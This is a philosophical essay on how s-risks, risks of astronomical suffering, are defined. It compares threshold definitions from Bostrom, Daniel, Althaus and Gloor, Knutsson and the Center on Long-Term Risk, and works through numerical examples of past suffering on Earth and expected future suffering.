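# What counts as an s-risk: how risks of astronomical suffering are defined and how they differ from lesser suffering risks

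## The question and the ideas it rests on

An s-risk, short for "suffering risk", is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The term comes from the part of ethics that deals with the very long-run future. An older and better-known term in that field is "existential risk", the risk that humanity dies out early or permanently loses most of its potential. Writers on s-risks mostly have in mind futures with far more sentient beings than Earth has ever held, such as animals on other planets or minds that run on computers. They disagree about how much suffering a future must involve for the risk of it to count as an s-risk.

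The disagreement causes trouble in ordinary use. Laura Leighton posted a *Question about terminology for lesser X-risks and S-risks* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Leighton pointed out that a meteor can be called a "catastrophic risk" if it would cause widespread destruction or an "existential risk" if it would wipe out humanity, but the only term for aliens on factory farms is "s-risk". The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group in the field, uses that term only for astronomical or unimaginable amounts of suffering. Leighton wanted a term for an amount that merely deserves consideration.

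A researcher who had worked on reducing s-risks replied that they had no perfectly clear definition either, but that they used the term for risks of suffering that is both astronomical in scale and large enough to make the value of the future negative. The alien farms would qualify if the aliens' suffering outweighed the positive value in the lives of other future beings. For suffering that is significant but falls short of that, the researcher suggested something like "catastrophic suffering risk". They thought Leighton need not worry much about which side of the line a case falls on, since a risk just below it should be treated the same as one just above it. Existential risks differ sharply from merely catastrophic ones because humanity can never recover from an existential catastrophe, but the researcher saw no such sharp difference between s-risks and lesser suffering risks.

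Leighton then asked whether a future of negative value is one that is worse than human extinction. The researcher said yes, and that this felt like a natural threshold. Leighton also mentioned having probably wasted time deciding whether a planned piece of writing was about an s-risk at all, instead of writing it.

Three claims need testing: that the bar is the point where suffering makes the future worse than nothing, that "catastrophic suffering risk" is a fair name for what lies below it, and that nothing changes sharply at the bar. Other writers have published definitions that put the bar elsewhere, and Leighton found it odd that the milder risk should get the longer and grimmer name. The reply's first and third claims are also in some tension, because if extinction becomes the better outcome at the bar, one might expect something important to change there.

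### Risk, expected value and the value of a future

A risk is a chance that something bad will happen, and a catastrophe is the bad thing itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gives the example of the first atomic bomb test, which some people at the time worried might "ignite" the atmosphere in a runaway chain reaction. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk of its day, because people have to act on the best estimates they have. In the same way, an s-risk can be real even if no suffering catastrophe ever follows. A catastrophe can also happen slowly. Bostrom's list includes "whimpers", in which a civilisation drifts gradually and irrevocably away from everything of value.

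The forum researcher's bar for an s-risk concerns only how bad an outcome would be, not how likely it is. A one-in-a-million chance of a galaxy of tormented minds would still be an s-risk by that standard, though the low probability affects how much effort people should spend on it. Writers in this field combine badness and likelihood using expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000 units of value, with a 90 per cent chance of losing nothing, is an expected loss of 100 units.

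Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) applies this arithmetic to very large numbers of future lives. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there will be about 10^16 lives of a century each. Lowering the probability of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point (one in 100 million) would then save an expected 100 million lives. If future minds run mainly on computers, Bostrom's lower bound for the number of possible lives rises to 10^52. The same arithmetic applies to misery. If one in a billion of those 10^52 lives were wretched, the future would hold 10^43 wretched lives.

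These sums assume that value adds up, which Bostrom acknowledges is a simplification. He supposes that people's lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. The idea of a future with "negative value" extends this method to bad lives by counting them as negative. The value of the future is then everything good in it minus everything bad, and a future is net negative when the total is below zero.

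The forum researcher's bar is difficult to apply because subtracting suffering from happiness requires a common unit. Suppose the future holds 1,000 units of happiness and the alien farms add 400 units of suffering. If one unit of happiness makes up for one unit of suffering, the future is worth 600 and the farms fall below the bar. If it takes three units of happiness to make up for one of suffering, the future is worth minus 200 and the farms are above the bar. Philosophers call this ratio an exchange rate, and two people who use different rates can agree on every fact about the farms and still disagree about whether they amount to an s-risk.

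### Bostrom's definitions and the empty column

Bostrom's 2002 paper introduced the notion of existential risk, meaning any risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The 2013 definition requires extinction to be "premature", so if humanity died out after fulfilling most of its potential, that would not be an existential catastrophe. It also specifies potential for *desirable* development, which, as Bostrom acknowledges, brings a value judgement into the definition.

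Both versions measure permanent loss. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible but "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover. The amount of suffering in those ten years does not affect the classification. Most of the 2013 paper's examples of a permanently flawed future also involve missing good, such as machines that replace people but have no consciousness, or vast numbers of minds far less happy than they might have been. One example does involve misery, with a small population scraping by in a wrecked ecosystem. It qualifies because it would be a dismal waste of what humanity could have achieved.

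In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves discusses whether a definition of existential catastrophe should refer to lost potential or to lost expected value. The choice matters for how the definition treats suffering. If a civilisation could flourish but would almost certainly end in misery, its extinction would destroy its potential but raise the expected value of the future.

Bostrom changed his position on whether extinction is an existential catastrophe when the alternative is a net-negative future. In 2002 he wrote that if it really were better not to exist, humanity's collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. By 2013 he counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even one that some theories of value would judge fairly benign. He added that one existential catastrophe can be a good thing if it forestalls a worse one, as an extinction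 that prevented a net-negative future would.

Both papers sort risks on a grid. The 2002 grid has six cells, which combine three sizes of affected group (personal, local and global) with two degrees of harm (endurable and terminal). For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. Probability is a third dimension, which the grid does not show.

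In 2013 Bostrom expanded the grid. Scope now runs from personal through local and global to trans-generational, which covers many generations, and pan-generational, which covers all or almost all of them. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing (death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life). For a single person, examples of the three grades are the loss of a hair, the theft of a car and a fatal crash. Existential risks are those with pan-generational scope and crushing severity.

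Bostrom then added one more level to each axis, in brackets. On the scope axis, "cosmic" comes after pan-generational and describes a disaster that would also destroy the potential of the reachable universe to produce intelligent or self-aware beings. On the severity axis, "hellish" comes after crushing. Bostrom explains in a footnote that on some theories of value a state of being can be much worse than death, gives horrible incurable diseases as the example, and says that the paper will not explore these possibilities. The hellish column contains no outcomes. That is reasonable for a paper about losing the future, but it left the standard classification of large risks with a category for fates worse than extinction and no examples in it.

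### How suffering got a word of its own

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, revised until 2019), Brian Tomasik considered what would happen if humans or their descendants colonised space. He expected suffering to multiply even if people with recognisably human values stayed in charge. Colonists might take wild animals to other planets, where the animals would suffer as they do on Earth. Colonists might also run simulations detailed enough for the creatures inside to feel pain. Advanced AI systems might depend on huge numbers of what Tomasik calls suffering subroutines, small programs that resemble the brain's pain processes closely enough to suffer.

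Tomasik gave a probability of about 70 per cent that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it reduced. This estimate leaves out happiness, so it does not mean there is a 70 per cent chance that the future will be net negative.

Tomasik also considered the objection that aliens might colonise this part of the universe if humans stay at home. Suppose that colonisation under human values would cause half a unit of suffering, and that colonisation by aliens, or by forces on Earth that had escaped human values, would cause a full unit. If there is an even chance that human values lose control, the expected suffering from Earth's colonisation is 0.75 units. If humans stay at home, the expected suffering is one unit multiplied by the probability that the aliens come. Colonising is therefore the better choice only if that probability is above 75 per cent. Tomasik found it hard to be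 so confident, though he stayed unsure of the overall answer. Comparing two amounts of suffering in this way doesn't require a threshold. People need one only when they want to define a category that includes some risks and excludes others.

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor proposed suffering risks as a separate category in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They credited Tomasik with essentially coining the term "suffering risk" and noted that Bostrom had used "hyper-existential catastrophe" for the idea. They wanted a separate term because Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk puts events that lead to vast suffering in the same class as events that merely end humanity or stunt it. Many value systems, they argued, do not regard extinction as the worst possible outcome, and using one term for both extinction and vast suffering hides this.

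Many people also used "existential risk" to mean only extinction. Althaus and Gloor cite the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which in 2016 described its subject as "human extinction-level risks". Leighton, in a later forum post, takes "existential" to mean "relating to existence or being alive", which leaves out futures in which humanity survives but loses its prospects.

The distinction also affects what people should do. Althaus and Gloor compare work against extinction to buying lottery tickets over all the possible futures. A few tickets win a utopia, many win a mixture of happiness and serious suffering, and some win horrors on an unprecedented scale. Whether to buy depends on how much happiness the buyer thinks it takes to offset suffering. Suppose two people both expect ten units of happiness for every unit of suffering. The one who thinks one unit of happiness is enough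 to offset one of suffering should buy. The other, who thinks it takes a hundred, should not, and would do better to work on removing the worst tickets from the draw. If they had only the term "existential risk", these two people would have difficulty stating what they disagree about.

Finally, some futures could contain an s-risk without containing an existential risk. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. They call this an s-risk, even though there are ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one and humanity's potential is almost intact. The forum researcher requires the suffering to outweigh the good, so would not call it an s-risk unless suffering were given enormously more weight than happiness or each unhappy life were vastly worse than a happy life is good.

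That case separates two of the three kinds of definition now in use. Althaus and Gloor's expected-share definition requires suffering that is significant relative to the future suffering that people should expect and could affect. The forum researcher's net-negative definition requires astronomical suffering that outweighs everything good in the future. The Earth-history definition, which Max Daniel proposed in the Center on Long-Term Risk talk *S-risks* (2017), requires severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Alien farms with a thousand times the misery of Earth's whole past would easily meet Daniel's definition, but they might not meet the net-negative one, because the future containing them could still be very good on balance.

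## First view: more suffering than Earth has ever contained

Daniel's definition, in the version that the Center on Long-Term Risk published, sets the threshold at "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", in an amount "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". The Center has since put a different definition at the top of that page, but many writers still use Daniel's.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, changed "cosmic" to "astronomical" and kept the rest. Tobias Baumann, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, used almost the same sentence in the book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022). The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, quotes Baumann's sentence as a concise explanation of the term. The entry *Risks of Astronomical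 Suffering (S-risks)* on the discussion site LessWrong uses "intense" instead of "severe".

### What the wording requires

Severity is how bad things are for one individual. In the talk *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, Daniel compares the severity of s-risks to that of factory farming. People commonly think that hens in battery cages have lives so bad that it would be better not to bring them into existence. An s-risk is about as severe for each victim but affects far more of them.

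Sotala and Gloor look for evidence that human lives can be this bad too. They cite a survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, most of whom judged that incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death. The survey recorded predictions rather than experience, and people may misjudge conditions they haven't lived with, so Sotala and Gloor add that some people in countries with voluntary euthanasia do choose to die. They also add outcomes to the "hellish" column that Bostrom had left empty: long torture followed by death for one person, and a "global hellscape" for a civilisation.

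The suffering need not be the worst imaginable. Knutsson starts from a world that contains only torment and slaughter, then considers less horrific versions of it. If somewhat fewer beings suffer, or they suffer less but are still in an awful state, the risk of such a world is still an s-risk.

Severe suffering also has to occur on a huge scale. Daniel's talk opens with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a man wants an uploaded human mind called Greta to work as a virtual butler. When Greta refuses, he speeds up time for her so that she spends many months in solitary confinement while only a few seconds pass for him. According to the written version of the talk on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site, this is not an s-risk. It would become one if a vast population of uploads across the universe shared Greta's fate. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single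 star might support 10^25 minds and that humanity might eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies, so hellish conditions for even a small fraction of lives could amount to an s-risk.

None of these writers attaches a number to "vastly exceeding". Baumann (2017) describes factory farming in an introductory essay as structurally similar to some s-risks but smaller, and adds in a footnote that s-risks are not necessarily many orders of magnitude larger than present-day sources of suffering. Mat Rozas, reviewing *Avoiding the Worst* in *Review of the book* (2023), finds the threshold too high because the rise of industrial animal farming does not count as an s-risk that came true. Rozas would prefer to call any possible future with "substantial amounts of suffering" an s-risk. That would give Leighton a word for the smaller alien farms, but it would leave no separate word for the astronomical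 cases.

Because the benchmark is all suffering on Earth "so far", it rises every year, and a disaster that would have exceeded it in 1900 might not exceed it today.

Writers also differ on whether the suffering must be involuntary. Daniel said "severe involuntary suffering" in the talk, but the written definition omits "involuntary". In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (2023), DiGiovanni focuses on involuntary suffering but states that this is not essential to the definition. DiGiovanni chose this focus because fewer people would dispute that all involuntary suffering is bad, and the arguments for reducing s-risks work either way.

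The condition would matter for beings who suffer terribly and still want to go on living. When someone raised this case after the talk, Daniel answered that there are usually practical reasons to respect such a preference. But Daniel found it implausible that no amount of suffering could be worse than not existing, since most people would choose an hour of dreamless sleep over an hour of torture. Beings can also want to live without consenting to their suffering, as a prisoner under torture may want to live and still want the torture to stop. Suffering that beings truly choose, as some mountaineers and ascetics do, is unlikely to make up much of an astronomical total, so the condition would rarely change what counts as an s-risk.

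### The case for the definition

The definition's main attraction is that it compares suffering only with other suffering. In 2019, the Center on Long-Term Risk added an example to Daniel's text in which suffering fills a quarter of the universe and happiness fills the other three quarters. Whether this future is good on balance depends on the exchange rate between happiness and suffering. But people who use different rates can still agree that the risk of this future is an s-risk, because a quarter of the universe would hold vastly more suffering than Earth's past. Under the net-negative definition, they would have to settle their ethical disagreement first.

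Sotala and Gloor show how widely this agreement could extend. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, might accept an astronomical number of miserable lives if that made possible an even larger number of happy ones, but they would prefer the happy lives alone. People who believe in rights can object that a mind with no way to escape its torment has lost any meaningful autonomy. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to helping the worst off, would want to end the misery before creating more happy lives. These groups would disagree about how much to sacrifice to prevent an s-risk, but they could all recognise one. Sotala and Gloor suggest that they cooperate on measures that reduce either the risk of astronomical suffering or the risk of extinction without increasing the other.

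A threshold based on past suffering also stays the same when forecasts change. Two people who expect very different things of the next million years can still compare their forecasts against the same history.

Someone could fairly ask why a mixed future that is mostly wonderful should be on a list of disasters. Knutsson thinks it should be if it contains vast severe suffering, and draws on the ethics of risk, which studies when people may expose others to danger. One of Knutsson's examples is a driver who slightly endangers pedestrians while rushing a badly injured person to hospital. That seems right if the trip is likely to spare the passenger chronic pain. The same driving would be much harder to justify if its only purpose were to make someone's pleasure more intense, which Knutsson calls a "pure benefit", meaning one that does not reduce anything bad.

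Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on who consents to it and who benefits. A hermit who goes for a risky swim does little wrong, because the hermit chose the swim, enjoys it, and affects nobody else. Knutsson argues that large-scale space colonisation is different because future beings cannot consent, the possible harm to them is extreme, and the happy lives that might justify the risk would belong to others.

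Knutsson makes this argument mainly about a choice between possible futures, where the victims in a bad future would be different individuals from the happy people in a good one. The same argument applies to a future that contains both groups, since those who suffer gain nothing from the happiness of others. Knutsson also doubts that positive value exists at all, but the analysis does not depend on that doubt.

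These reasons are strongest when somebody imposes the risk, and weaker when suffering arises without anyone's intervention, as it might among wild animals on a distant planet. For those cases, Knutsson offers a simpler idea: an s-risk can be seen as a very large number of personal disasters. A serious illness is a disaster for the patient even if most of the city is healthy. A classical utilitarian can accept this and still believe that the future as a whole is worth having.

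### How high the bar is

Applying the definition requires an estimate of how much suffering Earth has already contained. The simplest method is to count past lives and assume that every one involved severe suffering. This sets the benchmark as high as it can reasonably be, whichever beings are counted. The future scenario to compare with it has 10^25 minds around one star, and one in a billion of them suffers severely, for a total of 10^16 victims.

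If only humans count, the usual figure is about 117 billion people ever born, from the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* In the 2021 version, Kaneda and Haub start the count in 190,000 BCE and expect the total to reach about 121 billion by 2050. The estimate is uncertain because, as the article acknowledges, there are no demographic data for more than 99 per cent of human existence. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method, and notes that estimates of the world's population in 10,000 BC range from 1 million to 20 million. The uncertainty hardly matters here, because the imagined future has about 85,000 victims for every human ever born, and would still have about 8,500 if the true number of births were ten times higher.

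Counting farmed animals raises the benchmark considerably. DiGiovanni cites at least 10 billion land animals killed for meat each year since 1970, rising to about 70 billion by 2020. If the number rose steadily, it averaged 40 billion a year, or 2 trillion over the 50 years. This may be a little low, since a steady rise implies about 60 billion deaths in 2012, while Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate of 68 billion. Rounding up to 10 trillion leaves room for earlier centuries, the years since 2020 and farmed fish. With that total, the future has about 1,000 victims for every past life.

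The numbers for wild animals are assumptions, chosen only to show the order of magnitude. If 10 trillion wild vertebrates, most of them fish, have been alive at any one time for 500 million years, and each lived for a year, then 5 × 10^21 have lived in total. If 10^19 insects have been alive at any one time for 400 million years, and each also lived for a year, the total is 4 × 10^27.

| Who counts | Past lives on Earth | Victims in the imagined future, compared with past lives |
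|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1.2 × 10^11 | about 85,000 times as many |
| Humans and farmed animals | 10^13 | about 1,000 times as many |
| Wild vertebrates as well | 5 × 10^21 | one for every 500,000 |
| Insects as well | 4 × 10^27 | one for every 400 billion |

The benchmark rises by more than 16 orders of magnitude from the top of the table to the bottom. If only humans count, the imagined future is an s-risk by almost any reading of "vastly". If farmed animals count too, it is still an s-risk if "vastly" means a hundredfold, but not if it means a millionfold. With wild vertebrates added, it is far from qualifying. With insects included, it would not qualify even if all 10^25 minds were in torment.

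The same choice affects the dispute about factory farming. The 2 trillion land animals killed between 1970 and 2020 outnumber all the humans ever born by about 17 to one. In 1960, the coming growth of factory farming might have looked close to an s-risk to someone who left wild animals out of the count, but it would have been a tiny addition to the total for someone who included them.

Counting every life equally is crude, because an insect may feel much less than a human, or nothing, and lives for a far shorter time. But the imagined future would match the bottom row only if an average insect's lifetime of suffering counted for as little as one 400-billionth of a tormented mind's. The length of the future matters as well. If the star supported its population for a billion years, with each mind living for a century, there would be 10 million generations and 10^23 victims. That is 20 times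 the number of past lives with wild vertebrates included, but only one for every 40,000 past lives once insects are counted.

So the definition avoids one exchange rate but needs another, because people have to agree on how the suffering of a hen, a herring or a beetle compares with that of a human or a digital mind. Oddly, the more weight someone gives to insect suffering, the higher the threshold becomes and the fewer future disasters count as s-risks. A person deeply troubled by suffering in nature would have to say that the torment of 10^16 minds does not qualify as an s-risk.

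A defender of the definition can answer that it is meant for disasters on a cosmic scale, which exceed every version of the threshold. If people settled 10 million galaxies with 100 billion stars each, and every star had 10^16 victims, there would be 10^34 victims, about 2.5 million times the number in the bottom row. This reply is sound for colonisation on that scale, but whether a disaster around a single star, or a few thousand stars, counts as an s-risk still depends on unsolved questions about which animals can suffer and how much.

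### Headaches in paradise

Rozas raises a different difficulty with a scenario in which people spread throughout the universe and live amazing lives, except that each has a very mild unpleasant sensation for a few minutes. Rozas argues that this future is "a very serious s-risk" under Baumann's definition, because the tiny discomforts add up to an enormous total.

Suppose a future that almost anyone would be glad to live in contains 10^35 people, each of whom has a ten-minute headache a thousandth as bad as torture. Added together, the headaches are equivalent to about 2 × 10^27 years of torture. If every human ever born had been tortured for a century, the total would be about 10^13 years, which is less than a hundred-trillionth as much.

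However, Rozas paraphrases the definition as "astronomical amounts of total suffering", leaving out the word "severe", which is in the sentence Knutsson quotes from Baumann's book. A mild headache is not severe suffering, however many people have one, so the headache utopia is not an s-risk under the full wording.

Rozas considers two alternatives to the total view. The first uses average well-being instead of the total. But in a world where everyone is being tortured, adding people who are tortured slightly less would improve the average. The second counts lives in which the bad outweighs the good, which would overlook someone who is tortured for a year in an otherwise happy life. Rozas accepts that every option has unpalatable implications, and does not think that those of the total view are clearly the easiest to accept. Requiring severity is a smaller change than either alternative, because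 it keeps the total but restricts what counts toward it.

The same condition helps with a more general worry, that a little discomfort spread over many beings differs in kind from agony concentrated in a few. Sotala and Gloor describe a widespread intuition that no number of minor pains can add up to something worse than an instant of torture. A definition limited to severe suffering fits this intuition, but a utilitarian who thinks that minor pains do add up can still agree to use "s-risk" only for worse things.

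But "severe" can describe either an experience or a whole life. If the headache were instead a day of kidney-stone pain, the lives would still be amazing, but 10^35 people would feel pain that is severe while it lasts. This future is an s-risk if "severe" describes experiences, but not if it describes whole lives, as Daniel's comparison with battery hens suggests, because these people are very glad to have been born.

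Reading "severe" as a description of lives solves the kidney stone problem, but it requires weighing the suffering in a life against the happiness to decide whether the life is so bad that it would be better not to start it. The definition was supposed to avoid that exchange rate, and this reading applies it within each life instead of across the whole future. No exchange rate is needed if "severe" describes experiences. A splendid future can then contain an s-risk, but people who count mixed futures already accept that. The experience reading therefore fits the rest of the definition better.

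Neither reading deals with one kind of thinly spread suffering, in which the victims are a small proportion of a very large population. Suppose half of today's 8 billion people suffered severely, and that in a future population of 10^25 only one person in 10,000 did. A randomly chosen person would be far less likely to suffer severely in that future, but there would be 10^21 victims instead of 4 billion. The future is better if judged by the proportion of people who suffer, but the Earth-history definition depends only on the total. Knutsson's point about personal disasters supports using the total here, since torment is no easier to bear when a smaller proportion of people suffer it.

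A large civilisation could also easily cross a bar based on total suffering. *Concerns about Suffering on a Gigantic Scale*, a chapter of an online book, quotes the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours on how much the likelihood of s-risks depends on the definition. 80,000 Hours thinks the future could well contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen, because there may be so many more individuals living such varied lives, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely. The severity condition narrows the gap between these two likelihoods but does not close it. Even with the lowest benchmark, which counts only humans, a civilisation of 10^25 minds would have to keep severe suffering below about one mind in 85 trillion to have fewer victims than the number of people ever born.

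## Second view: a significant share of expected future suffering

The Center on Long-Term Risk used to measure s-risks against past suffering on Earth. Its page for Daniel's talk now begins by defining them as risks of events that bring about "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering.

This bar can be far higher than the old one. The imagined disaster around a single star had 10^16 victims, or about 85,000 for every human ever born. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that people will settle 10 million galaxies and 10^34 beings will suffer there. The expected number of victims is then 10^32, which is 10^16 times as many as in the single-star disaster. Someone who believed these forecasts would not count the smaller disaster as an s-risk, even though it would involve vastly more suffering than humans have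 experienced to date.

### What the words mean

"Expected" suffering is an expected value, so it can differ greatly from the suffering in the most likely future. If there is a 99 per cent chance of one unit of suffering and a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 units, the most likely future has one unit but the expected amount is about 101.

In their article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor limit the comparison to "action-relevant" suffering, which DiGiovanni explains as suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control. The limit matters because the universe may contain much suffering that nobody from Earth can affect. If 10^40 beings were suffering in galaxies beyond reach, a disaster with 10^34 victims would be only a millionth as large, and no risk that people could do anything about would qualify as an s-risk.

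It is less clear whose control matters. Intelligent life from Earth includes descendants millions of years from now, who might be able to help suffering animals on other planets even if nothing people do today affects those animals. Elsewhere in the same guide, DiGiovanni writes about causes of suffering that present generations can influence. Suffering in nature on distant planets belongs in the total if the control of remote descendants is enough, but not if people alive now must have some influence over it. If there is a lot of such suffering, including it means that a risk must involve considerably more suffering to count as an s-risk.

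The Center explains "significant" but not "cosmically", and the definition needs both words. Suppose everyone knew that humanity would never leave Earth and would die out within a century. A further expansion of factory farming might then cause half of all the suffering that people could still affect. That would be a significant share but hardly a cosmic amount. Gloor requires the suffering to be both astronomical in scope and significant compared with other expected sources. Gloor's example of astronomical scope is more suffering than Earth has contained so far. If that is the minimum, the definition still includes the old benchmark and the problem of how much insects count.

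### Why the Center changed its definition

Complaints from readers helped prompt the change. In November 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation, which then ran the research group now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, announced a fund to reduce s-risks from artificial intelligence. In the fund's mission statement, "worst-case risks" and "s-risks" meant the same thing. One reader looked up the second term and found Althaus and Gloor's example of a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones. The reader thought this sounded like "a pretty amazing outcome" rather than something to prevent, and worried that the fund saw human extinction as benign by comparison.

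One of the fund's managers answered that it did not. The managers disagreed about that comparison, and they wanted to avoid any action that was slightly good on some plausible moral views and very bad on others. The manager agreed to stop equating s-risks with worst cases, and said the group was already considering a new definition because of similar feedback.

Gloor later gave two reasons for the new wording in a comment on Michael Aird's post *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*. The first was that people had applied the old definition to a galaxy-wide utopia with occasional headaches. Calling such a future an s-risk seemed to imply that someone ought to prevent all of it. The Center never meant this, and many readers found it off-putting. The word "severe" in the old definition ruled out the headaches, but it did not rule out the future with 10^25 unhappy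 beings, which raises the same worry. The new wording leaves out "severe", so it excludes the headaches only if people expect much worse suffering from other sources.

The second reason was that the old definition included some risks that even people who care most about reducing suffering would not work on first. Gloor argued that calling these risks s-risks may lead people to conclude that s-risks in general are unimportant. Under the new definition, s-risks are unlikely to be a "rounding error" for most people who prioritize the long-run future.

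Gloor allowed a possible exception for people who think a utopia is as good as a dystopia is bad. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists expect the future to hold a million times more happiness than suffering, an estimate they consider far too high. For someone who accepted that estimate and valued happiness and suffering equally, all expected suffering would matter only a millionth as much as all expected happiness, so even an s-risk that made up 90 per cent of the suffering would be tiny by comparison. Gloor added that s-risks could also be negligible in practice, at least for people without a strong focus on suffering, if very bad futures are extremely unlikely or nobody can find a good way to prevent them. Gloor doubted that either was true.

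Aird found these reasons convincing and added the new definition to the post in 2022. Both reasons concern how people use the term "s-risk". Gloor wants it to refer to risks that at least some people would make their top priority. Whether the new wording does this depends on what "significant relative to" means.

### Share of the total or size if it happens

Suppose future suffering could arise in only three scenarios, at most one of which will occur. Scenario A is likely and mild, B is less likely and much worse, and C is improbable and terrible. Their combined expected suffering is 110.5 units.

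| Scenario | Probability | Suffering if it happens | Expected suffering | Share of total | Share if C's probability is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| B | 10% | 100 | 10 | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 90% | 99% |

If "significant" refers to a share of the expected total, C is clearly an s-risk, A clearly is not, and B is arguable.

The wording can also mean that the event would be large if it happened. On this reading, the comparison is between B's full 100 units and the expected total of 110.5. B then looks significant, because it would cause almost as much suffering as the expected total. C would cause about 90 times that total, and A less than 1 per cent of it.

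The two readings differ most on very unlikely events. For example, we could add a scenario D with a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a million units of suffering. That is about 9,000 times the expected total, so D easily qualifies by size. But D accounts for only about one hundred-millionth of expected suffering, far too little to qualify by share.

The sentence itself fits the size reading better, because it refers to the amount of suffering an event would "bring about". Gloor's second reason fits the share reading, since only a risk with a large share is sure to matter to people who want to reduce expected suffering. The fund manager also seemed to have shares in mind when suggesting in 2018 that "s-risk" should refer only to the few per cent of scenarios that account for most of the future's expected suffering.

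When the Center posted the new definition under the Effective Altruism Foundation's announcement of the fund, a reader tried to state it exactly and found three versions. In the first, an event counts as an s-risk if its occurrence would raise expected suffering significantly above its present level. This version wrongly excludes disasters that are almost certain. If an event with 10,000 units of suffering has a probability of 99.9999999 per cent, expected suffering already includes nearly all of those units, and the event's occurrence would add only 0.00001.

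Under the second version, an event counts if the difference in suffering between the future with it and the future without it is significant relative to the expected total. The near-certain disaster counts because it makes a difference of 10,000 units, about as much as the whole forecast. The third version compares the event with the suffering that people expect from other causes. This is probably the easiest to apply, because the event isn't included in the total it is compared with. Under the second version, if C's probability rose from 1 to 10 per cent, C would fall from 90 times the expected total to about ten times, so it would look less significant as it became more likely. Under the third version, C's probability doesn't affect the comparison.

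All three versions measure size, so none of them requires the event to be likely. Anyone who argues that s-risks deserve priority therefore has to state separately that they are likely enough. Another forum commenter pointed out that someone could care mainly about suffering in the long-run future, and believe that people can do something about s-risks, but still think s-risks so unlikely that helping animals today should come first. The commenter did not hold this view, but wanted to establish that the definition implies nothing about likelihood. Gloor agreed that this was probably the best way to think of the definition, and called it a useful "pointer" that would not withstand a lot of scrutiny.

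The share reading already includes a risk's probability, but stating the probability separately is still useful, even to people who always maximise expected value, because a risk can have a large share of a small total. Some philosophers also reject expected value for very small probabilities. DiGiovanni cites the view that it is irrational to prefer reducing a minute chance of an enormous disaster to reducing a much more likely but smaller one. In the table, C has 90 per cent of the expected suffering, and it would still have 90 per cent if its probability were 10,000 times lower and its suffering 10,000 times greater. Someone who held this view might want to work on C as it appears in the table but ignore the less probable version.

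### A label that depends on forecasts

More strangely, the last column of the table shows that when C's probability rises from 1 to 10 per cent, B's share falls from about 9 per cent to 1 per cent, although B is just as likely as before and would hurt just as many beings. The size reading has a milder version of this problem, because B falls from nearly the whole expected total to about a tenth of it. The reader who set out the three versions guessed that some people would find it unintuitive for one event to stop being an s-risk because an unrelated event had become more likely.

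A risk can also become an s-risk because a different risk has been eliminated. If researchers found a way to rule out C entirely, B would make up about 95 per cent of the remaining expected suffering, so it could then count as an s-risk.

This is reasonable for setting priorities. Someone with enough money to work on only one scenario in the table has less reason to choose B once C is more likely. Similarly, a disease can stop being a leading cause of death because another disease spreads, since "leading" is a comparison. But doctors also need to be able to call a disease fatal whatever else is killing people, and "s-risk" looks more like "fatal" than "leading". Leighton wanted that kind of word for the alien farms. Under the expected-share definition, Leighton would have to forecast the rest of the universe's suffering before knowing whether to call them an s-risk.

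Risks always depend on evidence to some extent. In Bostrom's example of the first atomic bomb test, the relevant evidence was about the bomb itself. Under the expected-share definition, evidence about a completely different danger can also change whether a risk counts as an s-risk.

Greaves raises a similar question about existential catastrophe, which can be defined either ex ante (by what people could expect beforehand) or ex post (by how things turn out). For definitions that use expected value, Greaves also asks what kind of probabilities they should use. If a definition of s-risks lets each person use their own probabilities, someone who gives C a 1 per cent chance may call B an s-risk while someone who gives it 10 per cent does not, and neither is mistaken. If the definition refers to the probabilities that the evidence supports, at least one of them is wrong about C, and they can argue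 about that. The second option makes more sense of "s-risk" as a shared term, though B's status would still change whenever the evidence about C did.

### How large a share, and of what

None of these writers gives a percentage at which a share becomes significant. The fund manager's suggestion comes closest, but it depends on the manager's stated assumption that a few extreme scenarios account for most expected suffering. C fits this description well because it has a 1 per cent probability and accounts for 90 per cent of the suffering. It is unclear whether B's share would be significant under this suggestion.

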